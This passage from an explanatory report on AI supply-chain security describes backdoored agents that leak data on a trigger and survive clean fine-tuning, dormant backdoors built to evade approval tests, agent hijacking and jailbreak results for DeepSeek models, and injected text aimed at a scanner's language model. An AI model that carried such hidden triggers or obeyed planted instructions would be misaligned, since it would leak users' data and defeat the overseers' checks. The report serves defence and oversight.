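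The researchers used two sets of simulated tasks. In the first, the agent worked in customer service. They planted the backdoor using examples from a shop, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from an airline and the rest from a general collection on using tools. In the second, the agent found things and completed tasks on websites. Here the clean data came from the same collection they had poisoned, without the malicious examples, which should give fine-tuning a good chance of overwriting the backdoor.

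After the agents had trained on thousands of clean examples, the trigger still made the customer-service agent leak data in more than 90 per cent of tasks, and made the web agent do so in every task. During that training the agents became better at their legitimate work, at least at first, so the developer would have seen only an improvement.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it correct answers, did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a model that they had trained on 5 per cent poisoned data and rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes through the tasks, the model's task success rate had risen from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, but the attack's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so the model was never penalised for leaking data.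 Even if they had contained it, a reward for completing the task would not discourage an agent from leaking the data and then finishing the task.

In the experiments on clean fine-tuning, the researchers had planted these backdoors firmly by poisoning half of the original customer-service examples and a quarter of the web examples, far more than an attacker could expect to slip into someone else's dataset. But an attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training data, so these proportions are realistic for this threat. The small size of the airline test is a greater weakness. The researchers ran its 25 tasks three times, which is enough to show that the backdoor survived but not to measure small changes in its strength.

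In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that survived further training less completely. Its trigger was the length of the input, so an attacker does not need to add any suspicious word. They first trained a model on programming tasks to reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions to the model, whenever the input passed a certain length. It did so every time once the input was a few words over that threshold. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack's success rate fell to about 40 per cent. No buyer would notice the difference in sorting accuracy, which was 91.55 per cent for this model and 91.68 per cent for one built on a clean base.

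A success rate of 40 per cent is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. An attacker who wanted a particular patient's X-ray to go unread might have only one chance, and would find the weakened backdoor much less useful.

Length is also an unusual trigger because ordinary data can contain it by accident. In another experiment, without further fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues trained a model to emit a command to email the whole conversation to an outsider once the conversation grew long. It did so correctly in 1 per cent of conversations under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and in 75 per cent of those over 700, without users having to type anything odd. In the news experiment, some ordinary articles could have been long enough to count as correctly labelled counterexamples.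 This may partly explain why fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, though the researchers did not test this.

The two studies differ in the model, the trigger and the malicious behaviour, so comparing them doesn't show why one backdoor survived fine-tuning so much better. One plausible reason is that Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on tasks similar to those in which they had planted the backdoor, while Wen and colleagues used an unrelated task. If so, a hospital that adapts a medical imaging model to chest X-rays is more likely to keep any backdoor in it, because the hospital chose the base model for its similarity to the new task.

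### Backdoors that become active after fine-tuning

In all of these experiments, an approving body could have found the backdoor in the base model if it had happened to try the right trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes even this possibility, because the trigger has little or no effect in the released model and starts to work only after a user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

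The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, worked with image models. They first fine-tuned several copies of a base model, to imitate what a future user might do, and looked for a faint pattern that would affect all the copies but not the base model. They then trained the base model to do the user's likely task and to respond to the pattern, and finally trained it to stop responding. The pattern changes each pixel by no more than about 3 per cent of the full range of brightness, so a person would probably miss it.

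Tests of the attack used photographs of house numbers, satellite and aerial scenes, and microscope images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. For the lymph node images, the attacker wanted the model to report "no tumour". The models included ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two common image networks, and CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text. The table gives the share of triggered images that each model put in the attacker's chosen category, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the approximate share for a sound model, which is above zero because some of the images belong in that category.

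| Images used for clean fine-tuning | Model | As released | After fine-tuning | Expected without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 10 categories | ResNet-18 | 7% | 54% | 10% |
| Satellite and aerial scenes, 45 categories | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87% | 2% |
| Satellite and aerial scenes, 45 categories | CLIP | 6% | 60% | 2% |
| Lymph nodes, 2 categories | ResNet-50 | 58% | 98% | 50% |
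| Lymph nodes, 2 categories | CLIP | 13% | 73% | 50% |

The highest figure, 98 per cent, is the least informative, because about half of the lymph-node images really are free of tumours and two older attacks did just as well in that test. The clearest result is for ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial scenes, where the trigger went from almost never working to working 87 per cent of the time. The best older attack managed 22 per cent there and was plainly visible in the released model.

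Jin and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts an image only if the trigger moves it from another category into the attacker's. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on lymph-node images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth. The trigger changed a correct result to "no tumour" in 72 per cent of the images that contained a tumour, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

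Fine-tuning on clean data can switch a backdoor on, as a small change to the two-weight model shows. Let the score be m(ax + bt), where m is a weight in the final layer, a is 1 and b is still −5. In the released model m is 0, so every image scores 0 with or without the white square, and even a test with the correct trigger would not reveal the backdoor. But m must be positive for the model to recognise collapsed lungs, so the hospital's fine-tuning raises it to 1. A collapsed lung now scores 1 without the white square and −4 with it.

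The real attack may work differently. Jin and colleagues say they have not established why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. They found that the attack worked better if the base model had already learned the user's task well when they hid the backdoor. They suggest that the harmful and useful behaviour then depend on the same internal features, which makes it hard to erase one and keep the other.

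### Why approving the base model is not enough

A dormant backdoor would defeat the simplest kind of approval. The health authority tests the base model, finds nothing, records the file's fingerprint and clears the model for medical imaging. The hospital confirms that the fingerprint matches, fine-tunes the model and tests it on ordinary X-rays. The trigger works only after fine-tuning, so the authority's tests miss the backdoor, and the hospital's tests miss it too because ordinary X-rays don't contain the trigger.

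An approving body could fine-tune the candidate model itself, on several tasks like those it would approve the model for, and search the resulting models for backdoors. This might expose a backdoor that is dormant in the base model. It would also cost more than testing the base model alone, and methods of searching for unknown triggers are far from reliable. The hospital would still need separate approval for its own adapted model, since no trial can reproduce exactly what each hospital will do.

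The attack also makes a model's origin more important. To plant a dormant backdoor, an attacker has to train the weights that people later download, so slipping a few images into a public dataset is not enough. If the authority knows who trained the model and can examine how they did it, an attacker has far fewer opportunities to plant one.

The most important of several limits on the threat is that the attacker has to anticipate the user's task. Jin and colleagues prepared their attack with the same kind of images as the user's and the same target category. When they moved from house numbers to handwritten digits, which have the same ten categories but look very different, fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost completely. The stricter success rate was 0.04 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for house numbers. A moderate change of source did not help the user much. When the attack used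 one collection of aerial images and fine-tuning used another, the rate for ResNet-50 was 87 per cent.

This requirement is an obstacle for a general image model that thousands of people will use in unpredictable ways. It is a much smaller obstacle for a model whose developer is seeking approval for chest X-rays, because the developer knows what hospitals will use the model for, what categories they need and where to find public X-rays of the same kind.

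The attack can also fail if the user's data include the images the attacker altered, with their correct labels. When all of those images were present, the success rate fell to zero. When a quarter or half were present, it averaged between 45 and 50 per cent but varied widely between runs. Relying on a popular public dataset is therefore risky for an attacker, because the user may fine-tune on it too. More clean data alone gives weaker protection. The attack on house numbers still succeeded 55 per cent of the time when the user had about 200 times as many images as the attacker.

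As released, ResNet-50 classified only 2 per cent of ordinary satellite and aerial scenes correctly, no better than guessing. The trigger may have done nothing partly because the model could not yet do the task. This makes hiding the backdoor less impressive technically, but an approving body that tests a general base model before adaptation would also be testing it before it could do its eventual task.

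The evidence so far comes from image models of moderate size. In the main experiments the user retrained the whole model. Only one run used LoRA, a method that uses less computation by training a small set of added weights, and in that run the attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The researchers added the pattern directly to the image files, so someone attacking a hospital would need a way to alter its X-rays between the scanner and the triage system.

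Fine-tuning erases many backdoors. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded 99 per cent of the time when the user froze part of the model and never when the user retrained all of it. In their own test of CLIP on satellite and aerial scenes, the success rate of another older attack fell from nearly 100 per cent to 2 per cent. A hospital can reasonably expect full fine-tuning to weaken a crude backdoor, but it cannot rely on this against an attacker who planned for fine-tuning.

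A corrupted base model can also expose the user's own data. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that an attacker can design a pretrained model that lets them steal the data a later user fine-tunes it on. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor (recounted in Haryati and Zychlinski, *Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026). An attacker could use one to steal patients' X-rays from the hospital, even if the model never misclassified anything.

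### Flaws that nobody planted

Fine-tuning preserves both backdoors and accidental flaws when the new examples don't trigger them, because training then has no mistake to correct.

Weakness to adversarial examples is the flaw that an attacker can exploit most directly. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. They cite work in which a single alteration made networks with different architectures misclassify many different images. A base model and a system fine-tuned from it have far more in common than those networks do, so an alteration that works on one may well work on the other. If the base model is public, an attacker can download it and experiment for months without sending the hospital's system any suspicious images.

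Hardening the base model may not prevent this, because the model may lose its resistance to altered images when it is fine-tuned.

Bias can pass to a new system in a similar way. Suppose a base model learned mostly from X-rays of adults and is poor at reading those of children. The hospital's fine-tuning data include few children, so fine-tuning does little to correct this weakness. In an illustrative test on 1,000 X-rays, the system is right on 96 per cent of the 950 from adults and 70 per cent of the 50 from children. Its overall accuracy is 94.7 per cent, only 1.3 points below its accuracy on adults. The hospital would find the problem only by scoring children separately.

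The tissue-slide models that learned the peculiarities of particular medical centres are a real example of a base model with this kind of fault. Whether a new system inherits the fault depends on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can reduce the model's reliance on these peculiarities if the data come from many centres and no centre's peculiarities correlate with a particular diagnosis, but it may not if all the data come from one hospital.

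Insecure code is a comparable problem for language models. A model that learned programming from public code was also trained on the mistakes in that code. If a water company fine-tunes it on examples that cover the company's coding style but not security, the model is likely to keep repeating those mistakes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with published weights, wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. This resembles a backdoor with a trigger, but the pattern alone cannot show that anyone put it there deliberately. It could be a side effect of training the model to handle those subjects in a particular way.

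Whether a flaw was deliberate makes little difference to the people who depend on a system, but it affects where an approving body should look. Separate scores for different groups of patients, scanners or programming tasks can reveal many accidental flaws but will seldom reveal a backdoor.

### Known cases outside the laboratory

The backdoor experiments in this section all took place under controlled conditions. Gu and colleagues made sure no cars were nearby when they photographed the stop sign, and removed the note afterwards. Boisvert and colleagues used simulated customers and websites. None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights and using it against a working system.

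However, attackers have used model-sharing platforms to distribute ordinary malicious software. Haryati and Zychlinski, who work for the security company JFrog, cite its 2024 discovery of model files on public platforms that ran harmful code when loaded. These files show that attackers are willing to use such platforms, but they are not evidence of backdoors in weights, which a scan for harmful code would not find.

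The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare. A user whose model performs well has little reason to investigate, and a single missed tumour or misread sign looks like any other mistake. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found a model on a popular sharing site whose file did not match its published fingerprint. None of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that the developer had updated the file and forgotten to update the fingerprint, so the mismatch was probably harmless, but a malicious replacement could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

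These studies also can't be used to estimate how many published models contain a backdoor. Their success rates apply only once an attacker has built a backdoored model and persuaded somebody to use it. A hospital is much more likely to encounter an accidental weakness, such as poor results on children's X-rays, and should test for those first. A planted backdoor deserves serious attention mainly where somebody would gain a lot from making the system fail, or where so many systems share a base model that one successful attack would reach them all.

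## Checking a model's origin and files before it is loaded

With some file formats, loading a model can run an attacker's program before anyone has tested the model. The health authority therefore checks a candidate model's origin and files before loading it on an isolated machine. It identifies the publisher, pins the exact version, verifies the fingerprint and signature, traces the parent models, obtains an inventory of the parts and scans the files. The hospital repeats the fingerprint and signature checks on its own copy, because someone could have replaced a file in between. These steps can catch impostors, altered files and ordinary malicious software, but not a backdoor in the weights.

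### Identifying the publisher

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its Hugging Face address was openai/privacy-filter, which gives the publisher's name and then the model's. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The instructions differed only in telling users to run a script that came with the files. On Windows computers, a part of the script that the attacker had labelled an integrity check secretly downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

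The imitation reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had usernames that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script before Hugging Face removed the repository.

The engineers interviewed by Jiang and colleagues preferred models from large companies. That preference protects a buyer only if the model really comes from the company. Following a link from the company's own website is safer than searching for the model's name and picking the most popular result.

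Even a correct name can lead to the wrong model, because someone else can take over the name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that requested the model by name would then download the replacement. The change is hardest to notice when the original publisher has first transferred its models to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs using the old address keep working. If an attacker then registers the abandoned name, the redirection stops and those programs download the attacker's model without interruption.

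The two researchers, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as a demonstration, without attacking real customers. Both services offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers, and gained access to the services' machines that ran the models. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names an attacker could claim. Google now searches its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared.

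### Fixing the exact version

The replacement models would also have passed a check against a registry that lists only names. Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific commit, a recorded state of the repository with its own identifying code. If an attacker recreates the repository with different files, it will not contain that commit, so the download will fail instead of fetching the wrong model. Specifying the commit also prevents an honest publisher's update from reaching the hospital before anyone has tested it.

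For sensitive systems, the researchers recommend copying the scanned model to storage the organisation controls. They also advise searching the organisation's code for model names, which can appear in default settings and example notebooks as well as in the main program.

### What fingerprints and signatures prove

A fingerprint is useful only if an attacker cannot make a different file with the same fingerprint. Suppose a simple method multiplies each weight by its position in the file and adds the results. The weights 3, 1 and 4 give 3 + 2 + 12 = 17. Changing the last weight to 5 gives 20, which reveals the change. But the weights 5, 0 and 4 also give 17, and an attacker could find such a substitute in seconds. Cryptographers designed methods such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, to make this search infeasible.

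A matching fingerprint shows that the file is unchanged, provided the hospital gets the original fingerprint from a place the attacker does not control, such as the health authority's registry. If the fingerprint is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

A digital signature connects the fingerprint to a particular signer. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. In this small example of RSA, an older signature method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7 and the file's fingerprint is 4. The publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The hospital calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4. This matches the fingerprint of the hospital's own copy, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file and its fingerprint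 were now 5, the numbers would not match, and the attacker would need the private key to make a new signature. Anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the hospital still has to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, deals with this by having signers log in through an identity service. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore also keeps a log of identities and signatures for later checks.

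A signature, like a fingerprint, does not show that the model was sound when it was signed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its seven partner agencies warn that such checks do not cover changes made before publication. If an employee plants a backdoor before the company signs the model, the signature is still valid. OpenSSF points out a similar gap on sharing platforms, where nothing indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train.

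### The current state of model signing

A model package can contain dozens of files, so signing software lists the files with a fingerprint for each, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The publisher then signs the list. A common standard for this has existed since 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it on behalf of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing platform, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

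Some publishers have started signing their models, but users have been slower to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) reports that enforcing this check when a server downloads a model is still manual. A server may therefore accept an unsigned or altered model unless someone has configured it to refuse.

Publishers often sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes releases in which the signature covers the weights but not the templates that format the model's input, so an attacker can alter a template without invalidating the signature. The remedy is to sign the whole release and verify all of it when the model is used.

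A model also needs a new fingerprint and signature after fine-tuning or compression, because either one produces a new file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte. At an illustrative speed of one gigabyte a second, fingerprinting a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. That delay is acceptable when a model first arrives but could be a nuisance every time a server restarts. The hospital's image model is probably far smaller, so the hospital has little reason to skip the check.

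### Tracing the parent models

The authority also needs to know which earlier models the candidate came from. A Hugging Face page can list a model's parent, but only if the developer declares it. The authority should then run the same checks on each parent as far as it can.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the family connections of 16,977 Hugging Face models that an automatic scanner had flagged for a security problem and the security company Protect AI had listed in its database. A flag is a warning rather than proof of an attack, and some flags are false alarms. The researchers examined 289 of the models more closely. Of the reports on these models, 237 concerned code that could run when someone loaded the file, 59 concerned unsafe operations while the model was in use, and none concerned a backdoor.

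Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 (1.5 per cent) had a parent that was also flagged. The paper's summary table could also mean that 57 of the 530 distinct parents were flagged, which would be 11 per cent. The first reading fits better with a separate count, in which 43 of the flagged models' 419 declared children were also flagged.

A flagged model rarely had a flagged parent. Most of these flags concern how somebody saved the file, not what the model learned. A developer can fine-tune a model from a clean file and save the result in a format that can run code, or start with a risky file and save the result in a safe format. Checking the parent's files therefore doesn't replace checking the fine-tuned model's files.

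The children of flagged models still seem somewhat more likely than other models to be flagged. About 10 per cent of them were flagged, while the 16,977 flagged models make up less than 1 per cent of the more than two million on the platform. The comparison is rough because many models have never been scanned. One popular flagged model for judging the mood of a text had 24 children, most of which had not been scanned. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format.

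The scanner does not look for backdoors in weights, so none of these figures measures how often child models inherit them from their parents. A low rate of inherited flags does not mean that inherited backdoors are rare.

The study also shows that developers pay little attention to warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub, a platform for sharing software. A reference does not prove that anyone runs the model, and the one mentioned most often is a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for testing. But of the 554 places the researchers examined where code loaded a flagged model in a potentially dangerous way, 553 lacked a safeguard or had it switched off. The researchers also found no fingerprint or signature checks in the recurring code patterns they studied.

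### Obtaining an inventory of the parts

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. For the hospital's base model, it might list the exact version, parent model, X-ray training sets, code libraries and known limitations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to require this inventory and a similar one for ordinary software from suppliers, and to keep both up to date.

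In *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends recording each dataset's origin, version and fingerprint, and how the developer processed it. It also recommends refusing to deploy models that lack a proper record of their origin. Developers can write this inventory in CycloneDX, a format that covers models and datasets. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists CycloneDX as the standard ECMA-424.

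The inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers discover that a public collection of X-rays contains poisoned images, the authority can look up which approved models used it instead of asking every developer.

However, an inventory's reliability depends on the person who wrote it, and a signature only identifies that person. The authority can check some entries against the files, such as the fingerprints and the list of libraries, but it can rarely confirm from the weights alone what data the model was trained on.

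### File formats that can run code

Pickle, the Python programming language's built-in way of saving objects, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Rebuilding a complicated model's layers may require instructions that fetch a function by name and run it. But the file can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. An attacker can use this to run code during loading, before the model has processed any X-rays.

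Weight-only formats such as safetensors prevent this. They store numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no instructions for the loading program to carry out. The eight agencies recommend such formats wherever possible and say they rarely have significant downsides.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An organisation can convert a pickle file to safetensors, but it has to load the original once to do so, and should do this on an isolated machine.

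Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, which the format preserves exactly. It also does not protect against other files in the package. The script in the fake Privacy Filter would have been just as dangerous alongside a safetensors file. Some models also come with their own code, which runs only if the user explicitly allows it. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had allowed this for a flagged model. The eight agencies add that attackers can hide pieces of a malicious program among the weights, though with a weight-only format, some other program would have to extract and run them.

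Another approach is to keep pickle but let it use only functions from an approved list. This can also block harmless models. In a test cited by Qin and colleagues, PickleBall, a loader of this type, blocked 51 of 252.

### How well scanners work

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it. Older scanners mostly look for the names of suspicious functions, which causes false alarms because harmless models use some of the same functions. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, follows the pickle instructions step by step but records the risky ones instead of running them. It then removes the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either just rebuilding a model or doing something else.

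The researchers tested four scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
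| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

An authority should reject any file that its scanner cannot process. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and, judging by the percentages, failed to process about nine more. If a user treated the unprocessed files as safe, about 16 of the 92 would get through. All three older scanners failed on seven files that exploit differences between how a scanner and a loading program unpack a model.

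False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. In an illustrative batch of 1,000 files, one of them malicious, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, would flag the malicious file and about 287 harmless ones. DITTO would flag it and about seven harmless ones. A specialist can investigate eight files properly, but may start approving files without checking them properly when there are 288.

The warning about Ultralytics/YOLO11, an image model, is probably a false alarm. The model has 100 direct children, more than any other flagged model in Nguyen and colleagues' study. All three older scanners flagged a file from it in the DITTO tests, but Qin and colleagues judged the file harmless because it used the suspicious function only to rebuild part of the network.

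DITTO's perfect detection score deserves some caution. It missed none of the 92 malicious files, but its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent, even if future attacks resemble those in the test. The researchers also assembled the test themselves and included two attacks they had discovered. Results depend heavily on the language model. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the usual model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The 24 it missed were simple demonstrations that did no real damage.

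An attacker might also add text to the file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work. The eight agencies advise users to assess security tools for themselves, because the tools' effectiveness can be hard to verify. For the authority, that means testing a scanner on known malicious files, and again whenever its language model changes.

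### Loading the model in isolation

Since a scanner can miss something, the authority should first load the model on an isolated machine with no patient records, saved passwords or other sensitive data, and no connection to the internet or the hospital's network. The eight agencies recommend this kind of quarantine for outside data, and the same reasoning applies to models. Staff can then record which files the model's code tries to open and whether it tries to contact another computer.

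Isolation would have stopped the false Privacy Filter from doing its main damage. Its script had to download the password-stealing program from the internet, and a clean machine would have had no passwords to steal. Staff might also have noticed the attempted connection, since a program that removes names from text doesn't need to make one.

A first run with no visible problems is weaker evidence that a model is safe. HiddenLayer found that the data-stealing program checked for signs that it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security teams often use for quarantine. The script also hid its errors, so a failed download would have produced no warning. Staff therefore need to monitor the machine from outside, and should erase it afterwards even if they saw nothing wrong.

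If the model passes, the authority copies the whole package to its own storage and records a fingerprint for every file. It can then test the model's behaviour, knowing that the results apply to the exact version the hospital will receive.

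## Testing a candidate model and searching it for backdoors

The health authority now has the model's exact files on its own machines, so it can test how the model behaves. It should begin with ordinary tests, which are fairly cheap to run and catch the faults a hospital is most likely to encounter. Searching for a backdoor needs different methods.

### Testing ordinary performance

The authority first measures accuracy on the patients the approval will cover, using X-rays from several hospitals and several makes of scanner. The developer must not have trained the model on these X-rays, because it could then score well by memorising them. Partly for this reason, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

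The authority should then score the model separately on children, each make of scanner and other subgroups. It should also try images that a hospital might submit by mistake, such as a blurred X-ray, an upside-down X-ray or an X-ray of a hand. If the model confidently ranks a hand as a routine chest, the hospital will need another way to catch such images.

A specialist with a copy of the weights should also attack the model by calculating adversarial examples, as an attacker could. The test report should state how much the specialist could change each image, because a model may resist changes of 1 per cent in brightness but fail at 3 per cent.

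Accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters in use. Researchers at Princeton University put 14 leading models through more than 500 runs of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and scored them on twelve measures of reliability borrowed from safety-critical engineering. In comments on a draft NIST guide, they called accuracy necessary but insufficient. They describe their findings as preliminary, but field reports on AI agents are consistent with them.

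### Published tests of DeepSeek's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, publishes tests that a buyer can consult before adopting a model. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025, CAISI compared three language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's published weights instead of using the company's service, as Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), so the results apply to the files that a buyer would download.

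Some of the tests involved agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent reads while it works. For earlier tests of this kind, CAISI used simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on the leading US models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

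The second result is more useful to a buyer than the first, because it gives both rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 96 per cent against 8. How relevant each test is also depends on the use. Hijacking would matter a lot to a water company whose agent reads emails from outside, but an image model that only ranks X-rays has no instructions to follow. The announcement was also political, with the US Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for some caution, although anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks.

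In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it comparable to one released about eight months earlier. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. The gap may be wider on the unpublished test because V4's training data included public questions, but V4 was also 14 points behind on a cybersecurity benchmark drawn from a public collection, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

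An approving body could copy two of CAISI's precautions. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look weak. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure that a setup mistake was not lowering the model's performance.

The 2026 evaluation reports capability and cost but not resistance to attack, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether V4 is harder to hijack than its predecessors. Neither evaluation reports a search for backdoors.

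### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model makes no mistakes at all on n test X-rays. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 X-rays and no failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A group of hospitals that takes 200,000 chest X-rays a year could still see up to 200 failures.

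The number n should include only cases in which the failure could have happened. If only 300 of the 3,000 X-rays show an emergency, the bound on missed emergencies is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If 150 of the X-rays are from children, the bound for children is 2 per cent. The authority would need 3,000 children's X-rays to support the same claim for children as for patients in general. Ten X-rays of one patient provide much less evidence than ten X-rays of different patients.

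If the model fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and if it fails twice, about 6.3. A developer may then adjust the model and try again, but each new attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of no failures in 3,000 cases. If the developer submits 20 equally bad versions and the authority tests each on fresh X-rays, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The authority should therefore limit the number of attempts and count the failed ones when it judges the successful one.

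The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. A NIST guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), sets out statistical methods for this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Even the wider figure would not cover different-looking images from a new scanner or images that an attacker has altered.

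### Why random testing misses a backdoor

Testing a model on 3,000 clean X-rays gives no information about a backdoor, because none of the X-rays contains the trigger. Trying triggers at random hardly helps. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need almost 200,000 years to try them all. Images are no easier, since even a three-by-three-pixel greyscale patch with 256 shades has about 5 × 10²¹ versions at each position.

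Short triggers are an exception. Kurita and colleagues used single rare strings such as "cf". A tester can insert each of 50,000 tokens into a hundred sample texts with five million runs of the model, which is feasible for a small model and worth doing. Testing every two-token trigger the same way would take 250 billion runs.

### How TrojAI tested backdoor detectors

Much of the evidence on better methods comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity that began work in 2020. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

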